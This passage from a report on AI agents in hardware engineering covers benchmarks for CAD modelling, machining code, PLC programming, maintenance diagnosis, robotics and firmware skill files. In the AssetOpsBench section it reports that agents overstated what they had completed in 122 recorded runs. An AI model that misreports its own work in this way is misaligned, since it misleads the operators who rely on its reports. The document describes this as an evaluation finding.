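*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether a model can get a part's shape right. It contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, such as bolts, gears, springs and pipe fittings. About half of the families take their dimensions from industrial standards. In the main task, a model receives four views of a part and writes a program that rebuilds it. In the other tasks, models edit an existing program or answer questions about a part from images or code.

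The main measure for rebuilt parts compares two solids:

overlap score = volume that both solids fill ÷ volume that at least one of them fills

Suppose a model rebuilds the logger's lid but leaves out all four screw holes. The correct lid has a volume of 11,818 cubic millimetres and the model's has 12,000, so the overlap is 98.5%, although nobody could screw the model's lid on. BenchCAD therefore also scores small features and the use of essential operations, such as sweeping a circle along a helix to make a spring. But the scoring ignores overall scale, so a high score doesn't show that a part is the right size.

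In one failure, the model drew a standard coil spring with evenly spaced turns and the wrong cross-section. The end turns should have flattened out so that the spring could stand on a surface. BenchCAD says such parts look right but fail when measured.

BenchCAD scores have risen a great deal since the team published its first tests in May 2026. AnotherWrapper, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a September score for models that could check their work visually (*BenchCAD (With Tools)*, 2026). The team then planned a second version for agents, with tools and several rounds of feedback. This version covers assemblies and circuit-board connections as well as single parts, according to *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) that also gives OpenAI's scores.

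| Date (2026) | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original version, code from images | 31.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Code from images, with tools | 84.3% |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | Version 2.0 | 59.4% |
| November | Unreleased OpenAI model | Version 2.0 | 87.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 2.1 | 83.5% |

Only the two scores on version 2.0 are directly comparable. Between May and September, models gained tools as well as ability, and a model that can compare its part with the original pictures will catch more mistakes. Fable 5.2's score doesn't show that it is better than Astra or worse than OpenAI's unreleased model, because Fable was tested on a different version.

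High scores may also partly reflect training on similar parts, since the original BenchCAD data are public. The BenchCAD team trained a small model (2 billion parameters) that scored 0.82 out of 1 on ten families of parts included in its training data. When the team left those families out of the training, the score fell to 0.46. Nobody outside the companies that develop the newer models knows whether those models were trained on similar parts, but a company with an unusual part should expect worse results than the headline score.

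The original BenchCAD parts also lack full manufacturing tolerances and assembly information. Version 2.0 adds assemblies, but rebuilding an existing assembly is easier than designing one, because an engineer has already decided how the parts fit together.

### Strength, movement and manufacturing rules

Other benchmarks test more of what an engineer needs from a part. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight models one attempt at each of 300 parts, working from a written brief and views of the part. Some checks were simple manufacturing rules: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm across, and no hole more than eight times as deep as it is wide.

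Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those (42%) met all the engineering and manufacturing requirements. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, met all the requirements for 30% of the parts. The other models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models tested were among the strongest of late 2026. An agent that could measure its own part would probably have caught some of the thin walls.

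A part can also be correct at one size and wrong at another, and a company that sells it in several sizes might not notice until a customer orders an affected one. In one case, a model designed a flange, a flat ring with bolt holes. The program's radius setting also changed the ring of bolt holes and a cone in the middle, which should have stayed the same. At the smallest radius, the calculated stress was 3.43 megapascals, about three times the 1.15 in the original design.

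Models found it much easier to edit an existing part than to design one from scratch. On the parts where Singh and colleagues could compare the two tasks, models succeeded at editing but failed at designing in 1,071 cases, and the reverse happened in 231. An engineer who wants a new bracket may therefore get better results by giving the model an old bracket and a list of changes.

The models did worst with moving assemblies. Given two parts, they had to find the faces or edges that meet, choose the type of joint and give its position. A simulator checked that the parts moved only as intended. Gemini 3 Flash's first choice of faces or edges was right for 62.5% of the pairs, but it got the whole joint right for only 19 of 120 pairs (15.8%). The grader accepted only the joint recorded in the original design or an equivalent one, so a different joint that also worked might have counted as a failure.

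EngDesign, an older benchmark, grades designs almost entirely by their calculated performance. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented the benchmark, which has 101 tasks from nine engineering fields. For each task, the model proposes a design, and engineering software or a custom program tests whether it meets the requirements. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of its attempts. The other models included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which have newer replacements.

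Only seven of the tasks concern mechanical systems. o3 at a high reasoning setting did best on them, passing six of 21 attempts. Seven tasks are too few to show much about mechanical design ability even in 2025, and the result is almost no evidence about a model such as GPT-6 Astra. But the method is sound, because a bracket that carries the load should pass even if it looks unlike the reference.

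*Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (Keil, 2026) also mentions steady improvement on two other hardware design benchmarks, CAD Arena and Keil's own LuxoBench. Keil still considers current models far from superhuman at hardware design, and his main concern is the loss of information between the computer and the physical world.

### Writing the machining instructions

A milling machine also needs a program to cut a part. Most machines use G-code, a list of text commands. For example, "G1 X40 Y10" moves the cutter in a straight line to a position 40 mm along one axis and 10 mm along another. A command with a wrong number is usually still valid, as is a wrong value written to a microcontroller register. If X40 should have been X38, the machine will cut 2 mm too far.

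*MillBill* compares two ways of writing G-code. In one, a coding agent reads the CAD files, writes its own geometry programs and calculates every movement. In the other, a language model chooses only the operations, cutters and cutting speeds, and conventional software in a harness calculates the movements. The harness then simulates the cut, compares the result with the design, and either corrects the plan or prompts the model to change it. It builds each plan up to three times.

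The test used 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which have to be cut from more than one side. A simulator measured how much of each part's surface ended up within 0.1 mm of the design, and how much was cut too deep. Cutting too deep is worse than leaving extra metal, because another pass can't fix it.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own G-code | 94.3% | 1.50% |
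| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own G-code | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own G-code | 7.9% | 38.99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the MillBill harness | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill harness with no language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |

On its own, the small Qwen model did worse than leaving the metal uncut, which would have scored 10.6% because some faces of the raw block already matched the design. With the harness, it beat both frontier models. Nearly all of the improvement came from the harness, which scored 97.0% from a standard plan with no language model. Choosing which sides to cut from mattered far more than the language model, since the score fell to 66.4% when the harness cut only from above.

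The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frontier agents. They had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator, while MillBill could use the results of one attempt to improve the next. MillBill's first attempt alone would have scored 95.6%, only slightly more than Astra. With a stricter limit of 0.05 mm, Astra scored higher, 90.2% to 89.3%. The experiment didn't test Astra in the MillBill harness, a combination that might have done better than either.

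Even so, giving the geometric calculations to conventional software is sensible. The frontier agents made many of their mistakes when converting positions from one side of the part to another or allowing for the size of the cutter. Such software does this arithmetic reliably, just as autorouters do much of the routing on a circuit board.

A score of 97.4% is the average share of a part's surface that was cut correctly, not the share of parts that were good. If a bearing hole makes up 2% of a part's surface and the machine cuts it 0.2 mm too wide, the part can score 98% and still be scrap.

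### OpenAI's talking device

A factory made one of GPT-6 Astra's designs. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on November 3, 2026, describes how the company's own models help engineers design and build physical products. Its main example is a small device for talking to Codex. OpenAI wanted to test whether Astra could create one without anyone directly changing its work.

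Astra designed the outside of the case and the internal structure that holds the components. It also chose the electronic parts, designed a circuit board to fit the case, and wrote the firmware and the software that connects the device to Codex. Two members of OpenAI's hardware team ran the project on the side and had a complete design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. Parolari (2026) reports in *OpenAI puso a GPT-6 y Astra a diseñar un dispositivo electrónico* that the prototype worked.

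This is a broader test than BenchCAD because the case and the board depend on each other. If the board grows by 2 mm, the case may need a new wall and the screw posts may have to move. Anthropic's electronics trial involved the same problem when Claude Fable 5.2 designed 3D-printed cases for its three devices.

The OpenAI device would still need several rounds of review and changes before production. According to the company, Astra didn't always allow for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, the tolerances or the details that workers need for assembly. An agent could get high single-part scores on BenchCAD and still make all of these mistakes. The reports don't specify how many changes there were or how serious they were, so it is hard to tell whether an engineer would need an afternoon or a month to finish the design.

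OpenAI also reports that its hardware and infrastructure teams use Codex and ChatGPT to create and change CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. The hardware team's use of these tools, measured in tokens, had grown 23-fold since February. This suggests that the engineers find them useful, but token use doesn't measure how much more they get done, because an agent also uses more tokens when it fails and starts again.

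### What the tests leave to people

MillBill's simulator has no clamps, and its cutters never bend, vibrate or wear out. It doesn't check the threads in screw holes or whether the part fits the machine. Six of the 100 parts were longer than the travel of a typical three-axis milling machine but still received scores.

Machinists deal with these problems when they cut the first part. If the program for a 10 mm slot is perfect but the cutter bends 0.03 mm away from each wall, the slot will be only 9.94 mm wide. The machinist measures it, enters a correction and makes another pass. An experienced machinist may also hear the cutter vibrating and slow it down, a skill that is partly tacit. None of this affects a MillBill score, because the simulated cutter always follows the programmed path exactly.

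Production engineers look after whole batches and the way parts fit together. They track how accurately the factory's machines work from month to month, decide which dimensions to inspect, and make sure a worker can reach the last screw with a screwdriver. They should notice that a batch of spacers is 0.07 mm too thick even though every spacer passed inspection. CADEngBench comes closest to testing this work because it includes moving joints, but it simulates one pair of parts at a time, without manufacturing variation. Neither CADEngBench nor MillBill scores the cost of making a part.

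OpenAI's device is better evidence about production because a manufacturer had to build it, but it is a single project with no published count of faults. A more useful test would have agents design a small assembly, order 50 sets of parts from two or three workshops, and count how many sets fit together without filing. Each round would be expensive and take weeks, whereas MillBill took an average of 16 minutes per part to plan, simulate and correct its programs.

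## Can agents program and run industrial and laboratory equipment?

A milling machine follows a fixed list of movements, but most factory equipment, such as conveyors, pumps and presses, also has to react to sensors. The computer controlling it is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). In 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote short PLC programs that usually behaved correctly, but it failed about three-quarters of the time in simulated plants where separate jobs shared equipment. Agents have also programmed real robots and a small sorting line, after people set up the equipment and described the task.

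### How a PLC works

A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan. In each scan, it reads all its inputs, such as buttons and sensors, runs its program from top to bottom, and then sets all its outputs, such as motors and valves. Fast machinery may need a scan every few milliseconds. For the large control systems in refineries and power plants, *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 to 1,000 milliseconds as an example. Variables can keep their values from one scan to the next, so a button press can still affect the machine an hour later.

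The international standard IEC 61131-3 covers the usual programming languages for industrial controllers. Structured Text looks like the older language Pascal, and Instruction List resembles a processor's low-level code. Ladder Diagram imitates the wiring of electrical relays, Function Block Diagram connects ready-made blocks with lines, and Sequential Function Chart shows a process as a series of steps. Most research on language models uses Structured Text.

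### A conveyor that restarts by itself

Suppose a conveyor has a start button and an emergency stop. The input `EStopOK` is true normally and false while the emergency stop is pressed in. An agent writes this program in Structured Text:

```
IF StartButton THEN
    RunRequest := TRUE;
END_IF;
Motor := RunRequest AND EStopOK;
```

The start button's input is true only while somebody holds the button down, so the program stores the press in `RunRequest`. The code compiles, and pressing the emergency stop stops the motor, but `RunRequest` stays true. When somebody clears a jam and releases the emergency stop, the belt starts moving on the next scan, perhaps while a colleague's hand is still in it.

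The repaired program cancels the request and then waits for a new press:

```
IF NOT EStopOK THEN
    RunRequest := FALSE;
ELSIF StartButton AND NOT StartBefore THEN
    RunRequest := TRUE;
END_IF;
StartBefore := StartButton;
Motor := RunRequest;
```

| Event | First program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses and releases start | on | on |
| Operator presses emergency stop | off | off |
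| Operator releases emergency stop | **on** | off |
| Operator presses start again | on | on |

`StartBefore` holds the button's state from the previous scan. Without it, a start button jammed down would restart the belt as soon as the emergency stop was released. The variable must also begin as true, or a jammed button would start the belt when the controller is switched on. On a real conveyor, separate safety hardware should also cut the motor's power, but the program must still behave properly after someone resets that hardware.

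### Compilers and formal verification

A compiler accepts both programs, but formal verification can distinguish them. A model checker searches every state a program can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Given the rule "after an emergency stop, the motor stays off until somebody presses start again", it would return the sequence of events in the table. But if an agent checked only the rule "the motor is off while the emergency stop is pressed", the first program would still pass.

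Two systems from 2024 combined language models with such checks. In LLM4PLC, an engineer guided the repairs, and the share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC used GPT-4o and divided the work among several agents. Its programs passed verification on 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026, *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*).

The robot maker KUKA and its owner, Midea, built a more capable successor, described in *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026). The agent reads the existing project, writes Structured Text, reviews it against a checklist and compiles it. It then runs the program on a live PLC runtime, where it can force an input to a chosen value and read the outputs. After every edit the harness discards all earlier test results, so the agent can't finish with a version it hasn't tested.

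In one example from a coking refinery's control system, a controller needed a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. The agent's program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent forced a low flow, saw an output of 2,500 instead of 500, and corrected the program.

Tu and colleagues tested seven models on 117 small tasks, using a model checker that the agents couldn't see. GPT-5.5 passed 82.1% of the tasks with the full harness and 71.8% without its tools and expert notes. But a program needed to satisfy only 80% of a task's rules to pass. If the conveyor had five rules, a program could break the one about restarting and still pass. The checker was also too strict in some cases, because it counted a rule as broken whenever its result was inconclusive. In a separate test of the checker's coverage, its results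 were inconclusive for all 174 rules for programs with timers.

The same harness did less well on 65 tasks that added a section of plant control to an existing project. With GPT-5.5, it averaged 65.4 out of 100 for how closely its outputs matched those of a reference program, barely above the 63.6 for Agents4PLC with the same model. The harness helped weaker models much more.

### Checking every scan

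A program can also be wrong for a few scans and then recover. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CycleBench, which compares a program's outputs with a reference program's after every scan. In one of its 301 tasks, the program had to move four stored bits along by one place. Shifting a 0 into 1111 should give 0111, but a program by GPT-4o copied the 0 into the first place and then into all the others, which gave 0000. A later reset hid the mistake by making the final outputs correct.

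Without feedback, GPT-5.5 wrote programs that compiled for 96.7% of the tasks and behaved correctly in every scan for 84.4%. Chen and colleagues also examined 157 programs by five models that ran but behaved incorrectly. Checking only the last scan would have missed the errors in 98 of them. In 42, the main fault was in handling resets and priorities, keeping values between scans, or detecting a change such as a new button press, the same problems that occurred on the conveyor.

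Most CycleBench tasks are small, with a median reference program of 29 lines. Across eight models, the pass rate fell from 87% on programs of up to 20 lines to 49% on those longer than 80. A finished control system can contain thousands of diagrams, according to Koziolek and colleagues, so CycleBench results are little evidence of how well agents could program a whole plant.

More checking doesn't always produce better programs. When Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC's released code with GPT-4o on CycleBench, SemaPLC passed 46% of tasks, while GPT-4o alone passed 73%. They had to adapt SemaPLC to the benchmark and limit its budget, so this doesn't test the system at its best. Still, the result suggests that SemaPLC's gains depend on the model and the set-up.

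### Simulated plants

A program can produce the right outputs and still fail if the machinery doesn't respond as expected. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected programs to simulated industrial equipment. In one failure, a program signalled a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. If the gripper closed more slowly than usual, though still within its permitted range, the lift rose without the part. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

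PLCWorld has 100 tasks based on patterns in 2,201 industrial project files and documents. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. Each program runs under several conditions, such as with slow and fast grippers. The table gives GPT-5.5's results when it wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback.

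| Type of task | Difficulty | Completed | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving machinery | Easy | 73% | 2% |
| Moving machinery | Medium | 76% | 7% |
| Moving machinery | Hard | 16% | 65% |
| Handling parts | Easy | 98% | 0% |
| Handling parts | Medium | 93% | 2% |
| Handling parts | Hard | 28% | 32% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of easy cases, 84.1% of medium ones and 24.5% of hard ones. A run could complete its task and still break a safety rule, for example by moving a machine that should have been locked, so counting only completed tasks would miss these violations.

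Kim and colleagues also put GPT-5.5 into versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, SemaPLC and another system, AutoPLC. None improved the results consistently. SemaPLC completed more of the medium part-handling cases than GPT-5.5 alone (95% against 85% in the matched comparison) but fewer of the hard ones (10% against 29%).

A program can pass the verification rules its agent wrote and still be useless. In one case, an agent had to program a gripper to hand a part to a receiver. The program kept the gripper closed until the receiver confirmed that it had the part, but the receiver could confirm only after the gripper let go. The agent had made the same mistake in its verification rules, so the program passed them all and then waited forever. An independent simulation, or an engineer who knew the machine, could have caught the mistake.

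These results probably understate what the best agents can do now, because GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra and wrote these programs without feedback. However, Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated plants with measurements from real ones, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and bending.

### A real sorting line

Kersting and Benndorf, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, connected a coding assistant to a real Mitsubishi controller. The controller runs a small demonstration plant that releases red, black and chrome discs onto a conveyor, adds inserts to some of them and sorts them into boxes. In their example, an engineer asks for a sequence of five discs. The assistant writes the Structured Text, using the names of the plant's sensors and motors, and the plant runs the sequence.

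The researchers gave the assistant the list of inputs and outputs, the controller's settings and some existing programs. The list didn't describe the physical layout, so they also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded, which way the belt moved and in what order the discs reached the sorting arms.

The assistant decided how to write the program, but the engineer started each compilation, approved the transfer to the controller, chose which stored values to erase and started the plant. Kersting and Benndorf designed it this way because a bad program can damage machinery. Their demonstration shows that generated code can run a real line, but they haven't yet measured how often it does so correctly.

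### Diagnosing faults and planning maintenance

Running a plant also means deciding whether a strange reading is a fault, how long a worn part will last and when to stop a machine. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of work with 141 questions about chillers and air-handling units, using sensor data, failure records and 11 years of work orders. GPT-4.1, the best of seven models, completed 65%, but only 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance.

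One question asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use for the following week. The chiller had been off for the previous six days, so its recorded power was zero. The right answer is that there isn't enough data for a forecast, but an agent that looks only at the numbers could predict another week of zeros.

Across 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed, similar to the small models' unsupported claims on the radio bench. They found another 160 in which an agent recovered badly from an error. When the researchers let the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

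The benchmark has since grown to 467 questions. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures are concentrated in questions that require counting across documents, combining data from several sources, and following links between pieces of equipment. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how a company stores its records, and better databases could help even if the model knew no more about chillers than it does now.

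Newer models do better when they have suitable software. In Li, Feng and colleagues' *PHMForge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of 99 tasks on engines, bearings, motors and batteries when it could call programs that implement published methods for finding faults and estimating remaining life. Without these programs, it completed 25%. The difference may exaggerate the programs' value in practice, because the correct answers to some tasks came from the same methods. Most failures with the programs available involved correct steps in the wrong order. Success also fell from 84.1% to 42.7% when an agent had to apply its approach for bearings to motors.

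An agent can also write the diagnostic software itself. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents data from some machines and two hours to build a program that would find faults or predict wear on machines they hadn't seen. The test used 24 public datasets, covering equipment from bearings to wind turbines. The score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the agent's program removes:

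score = 100 × (1 − program's error ÷ baseline's error)

GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 on average. If the baseline misjudged a bearing's remaining life by 100 hours, this score would mean an error of 57 hours. Only 6 of the 30 implementations of published methods that the researchers tried did better than Astra. This is impressive for equipment the agent had just encountered, though it had probably read about many of the datasets.

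The average understates how bad some predictions were, because the benchmark gives a score of zero to any program worse than the baseline. Five of Astra's 58 programs were worse than the baseline. When the researchers allowed negative scores, Astra's average fell to 33.8, slightly below Kimi K3's 37.7. A maintenance team would need to test such a program on new machines before relying on it, which could take months because the machines would have to wear out.

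An agent may also look only for evidence that supports its first guess, as one model did when it attributed every problem to a baud rate. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen and Truong, 2026) uses ordinary software to prevent this by making the agent choose a whole set of follow-up measurements before it sees any of the results. The system performed better overall than the comparison methods on public bearing and motor problems and on data from an industrial customer.

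All of these tests use recorded or simulated data. They include few of the clues a technician gets from standing next to a machine, and nobody had to stop a production line because of an agent's answer.

### Robots and laboratory instruments

A language model can control a robot by choosing every movement itself, but this is slow. It can also write a program beforehand and let the program make all the decisions. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) combines these approaches. A coding agent writes and tests tools that each carry out a complete motion, such as picking up a cup, and then chooses which tool to run after each motion.

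As with milling machines, robots benefit when code does the geometric calculations. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents based on GPT-6, found that code for calculating where to move helped a lot. Giving the model named skills that only repackaged its existing moves added little.

In Lei, Liu and colleagues' *From Digital to Physical* (2026), an agent called RoboCoach trains a robot's control software instead of moving the robot directly. It writes the training code, runs it in a simulator, and reads the errors, the training measurements and descriptions of what went wrong, which a model generates from videos of the robot. It then revises the code, returns to an earlier version or starts again.

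On 32 simulated tasks, RoboCoach with Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged a success rate of 80%, compared with 60% for the expert-written reference programs and 40% when the model wrote the code in one attempt. The reference programs came with the simulation platforms, so the comparison doesn't measure RoboCoach against engineers who had the same time to improve their programs. On four tasks with physical robots in two laboratories, RoboCoach's programs averaged a success rate of 68%, compared with 51% for the reference programs.

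The agent decided how to change the training code and which attempts to continue. People had chosen the tasks, written the initial code or its skeleton, and provided the robots. A success rate of 68% is an improvement, but a factory robot that failed about a third of the time would need a person to supervise it.

Robots also can't reliably tell when they have failed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write code for robots, laboratories and factories, cites a test of 13 systems that judge from images whether a robot has done its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. An agent that relies on such a judge will sometimes keep a bad program or try to fix one that already works.

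There is much less evidence about laboratory instruments. Li and colleagues describe a robot that completed a dye-mixing run without manual intervention, although someone still has to build and stock the bench. This run and the earlier thin-film experiment are useful because they show that an agent can run prepared equipment, but neither tests whether an agent could unblock a tube, notice a contaminated sample or recover from a spill.

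### How far companies have gone

The most detailed report of industrial use comes from KUKA. Programming and debugging the PLCs for a typical custom project takes its engineers about one person-month, and agents reportedly reduced this work by an average of 45% across several internal projects. KUKA uses the software as well as making it, so this is better evidence than a sales demonstration. But Tu and colleagues don't explain how the projects measured the saving or how many faults the engineers had to fix.

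They also quote an engineer whose team finished all the PLC code for an urgent customer job in one day, just before a holiday. The team planned to take the code to the customer's site after the holiday, so it had not yet run the customer's machines. The story is therefore only about how quickly an agent can write a program.

ABB, which supplies control systems to large plants, is adding Spec2Control to its commercial engineering tools. The system turns a written description of a plant into a Function Block Diagram. In one description, acid may enter a reactor only when the tank is between 20% and 90% full. In 65 test cases with GPT-5, 98.6% of the connections in the control strategies were correct. ABB estimates that the system could save 94% to 96% of the labour.

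Even so, an engineer has to check the whole diagram, because small error rates add up, as they do in circuit schematics. ABB's fertiliser-plant example has 32 connections, so at 98.6% accuracy per connection, the whole diagram would be right only about 64% of the time (0.986³²). A missing connection could be the one that shuts off the acid. In ABB's process, an engineer supervises the work, corrects and tests the diagram, and then deploys it.

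Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R also offer assistants for PLC programming, but Kersting and Benndorf note that these products lack controlled evaluations. The figures from KUKA and ABB also come from companies that develop the tools. A plant operator's year-long record of stoppages, near misses and corrections would be far more informative, especially if it included the times when an engineer rejected the agent's program.

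## How much does expert knowledge help when it is written down for the agent?

KUKA's PLC agent and the radio agents that Shah and colleagues tested in LoopHIL could all read expert notes while they worked. They also had specialised tools, so their results don't show how much the notes helped. IoT-SkillsBench, which appeared in March 2026, tested notes separately. With short notes by experts, an agent's firmware worked the first time in 95% of cases, compared with 69% without notes. Notes that a model had written from memory made no clear difference.

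### Skill files on three boards

Developers call such notes skill files. Each starts with a name and a description, so an agent can scan a long list and open only the ones it needs. An engineer can correct a skill file in a minute, but knowledge a model learned from expert data in training is much harder to change.

*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 firmware tasks that use 23 peripherals, which are parts such as buttons, sensors and displays that connect to a microcontroller. Easy tasks need one simple part, for example to blink "SOS" in Morse code. Medium tasks involve a communication protocol, such as the one a humidity sensor uses to send its readings. Hard tasks combine several parts, as in a safe that unlocks when someone types 1234 on a keypad.

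The team tried every task on an Arduino Mega, an ESP32-S3 board with ESP-IDF, and a board with a Nordic chip running Zephyr. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programs with no notes, with notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with notes by engineers who knew the boards. It made five attempts at each combination of task, board and notes, and a person checked the results on the real hardware, which took about 100 hours. The agent knew which pins the parts used, but it saw no compiler errors and couldn't test its programs, so any improvement came from the notes.

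The table gives the share of programs that worked. All rows except the last count only the first attempt.

| Programs | No notes | Notes by a model | Notes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks (36) | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Medium tasks (48) | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Hard tasks (42) | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| Arduino (42) | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| ESP-IDF (42) | 62% | 62% | 95% |
| Zephyr (42) | 57% | 45% | 93% |
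| All (126) | 69% | 67% | 95% |
| All, at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 75% | 98% |

The expert notes helped most on hard tasks and on the two frameworks that professionals use more. With the notes, only two combinations of task and board failed all five times. One involved a 5-volt clock module that made the 3.3-volt ESP32 board unstable, which no firmware could fix. The other involved a rotary encoder, a knob that signals which way it is turned. Manufacturers don't agree on which signal means clockwise, so a program written for one knob can read the direction of another backwards.

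### What the experts wrote

Li and colleagues didn't test the notes one at a time, so their results can't show which ones mattered most. The examples they published are mostly warnings about specific mistakes. For example, one Zephyr note ends with "Never assume physical voltage level."

Suppose a light on the board is wired between the power supply and a pin, so that it comes on when the pin's voltage is low. An Arduino program sets the voltage directly, so it writes 0 to turn the light on. In Zephyr, a separate file describes the board's wiring and marks this pin as "active low". The program writes 1 for on or 0 for off, and Zephyr uses the file to choose the voltage. A model with correct information about the wiring may still write 0 to allow for it, as it would on an Arduino, even though Zephyr already accounts for the wiring. The code compiles, but Zephyr treats 0 as "off" and sets the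 pin high, so the light stays dark.

In one ESP-IDF note, the experts recommended using an interrupt for signals shorter than about 5 milliseconds, because it makes the chip react as soon as the pin changes. If a shock sensor gives a 4-millisecond pulse for each knock, a program that checks the pin every 20 milliseconds will catch only about one knock in five. Another note names a file that programs must include to use a precise delay function, because newer versions of ESP-IDF otherwise report an error.

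Without notes, 11 of the 126 first attempts failed to compile or flash, and another 28 ran but did the wrong thing. With expert notes, every program compiled, but six did the wrong thing.

The expert notes were also much shorter than the model's. An average task needed about 300 input tokens without notes, 650 to 2,900 with expert notes, and 8,500 to 9,500 with the model's notes. But the agent wrote more with expert notes, producing 1,700 to 4,600 output tokens, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 with the model's notes and 1,200 with none. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. If they cost five times as much, a task would be 1.5 to 4 times as expensive with expert notes as with no notes, and 2.5 to 3 times as expensive with the model's notes. Expert notes are therefore not clearly cheaper than the model's, but the difference is a matter of cents, and far more of the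 programs work with expert notes.

### Why the model's notes did not help

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its notes without datasheets, error messages or a board. The notes could draw only on what the model had already learned, including its mistakes, and the agent received them as standards to follow. With the notes, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 11 to 7, but the number that ran and did the wrong thing rose from 28 to 35. First-attempt successes fell most on medium Zephyr tasks, from 10 of 16 to 4. Li and colleagues suspect that the notes reinforced wrong assumptions about particular platforms. Overall, the agent had three fewer successes out of 126 with the model's notes, a difference that could easily be chance.

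Before writing their notes, the experts saw the programs that the model had produced without notes, the compiler's errors and what each board did. The model wrote its notes without any of this evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that models are unable to write good ones.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave a model that kind of evidence, though on general computer tasks instead of firmware. GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% of the tests without notes, 42.9% with notes it had written in advance and 56.4% with notes prepared by people. An agent based on the same model then tried out draft notes, studied the failed runs and revised the notes. With the revised notes, the pass rate was 60.7%. Feedback seems to matter more than whether a person wrote the notes. For firmware, somebody would still need a board for the trial runs, but only once, because a good skill file partly records earlier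 hardware tests so that later agents don't have to repeat them.

The gain in IoT-SkillsBench is probably larger than an engineer should expect on a new project. The experts wrote their notes after seeing the model fail on the same 42 tasks that Li and colleagues used for the final scores. Nobody tested whether the notes helped with a part or a task that the experts hadn't seen.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had less built-in knowledge than current models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 91% of EmbedGym's simulated ESP-IDF tasks with only a compiler, so notes on popular frameworks may add little for a model like that. Notes on a new chip or a company's own circuit board should remain useful, because models' training data could not have covered them.

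### Searching the documentation

Experts can't write a skill file for every component, but manufacturers already publish extensive documentation for their chips. A register map lists each register's address and the meaning of its bits. An errata list describes known faults and ways to avoid them. These documents can run to more than a thousand pages, so agents often use retrieval, in which software searches for passages that match a question and adds them to the model's input.

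For the temperature logger, the datasheet would give the formula for the serial speed, and the register map would show which bit selects eight samples per bit. The errata list would describe any fault the maker had found in the serial port. O'Shei (2026), in *Texas Instruments grounds coding agents in silicon docs*, names wrong register addresses and missed errata as common mistakes by coding agents.

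A search can also return a correct figure that applies to a different situation. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes how engineers find a plausible value in a datasheet and stop looking, although another value applies to their case. For the logger's chip, Microchip recommends a timing error of at most 2% with 16 samples per bit, but 1.5% with eight. An agent that finds the 2% limit and stops looking could approve an eight-sample link with a 1.8% timing error.

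One remedy is to organise the facts before anyone asks a question. *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a datasheet into three linked parts: facts with their sources, a working model of the component's behaviour, and the code for communicating with it. An agent can look up how a temperature sensor encodes its readings, convert a sample reading to degrees, and get the code that fetches a live reading. The three parts use the same definitions, so the explanation and the code shouldn't contradict each other.

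In tests on ten components, DS2Agent raised a coding agent's score on 100 questions from 87 to 97 while using 45% fewer tokens. The largest gain was on timing, from 16 to 20 out of 20. The agent also used 73% fewer tokens to write the communication code. An agent that already scores 87 has little room to improve, so for common components, retrieval may now help more by saving tokens than by preventing mistakes.

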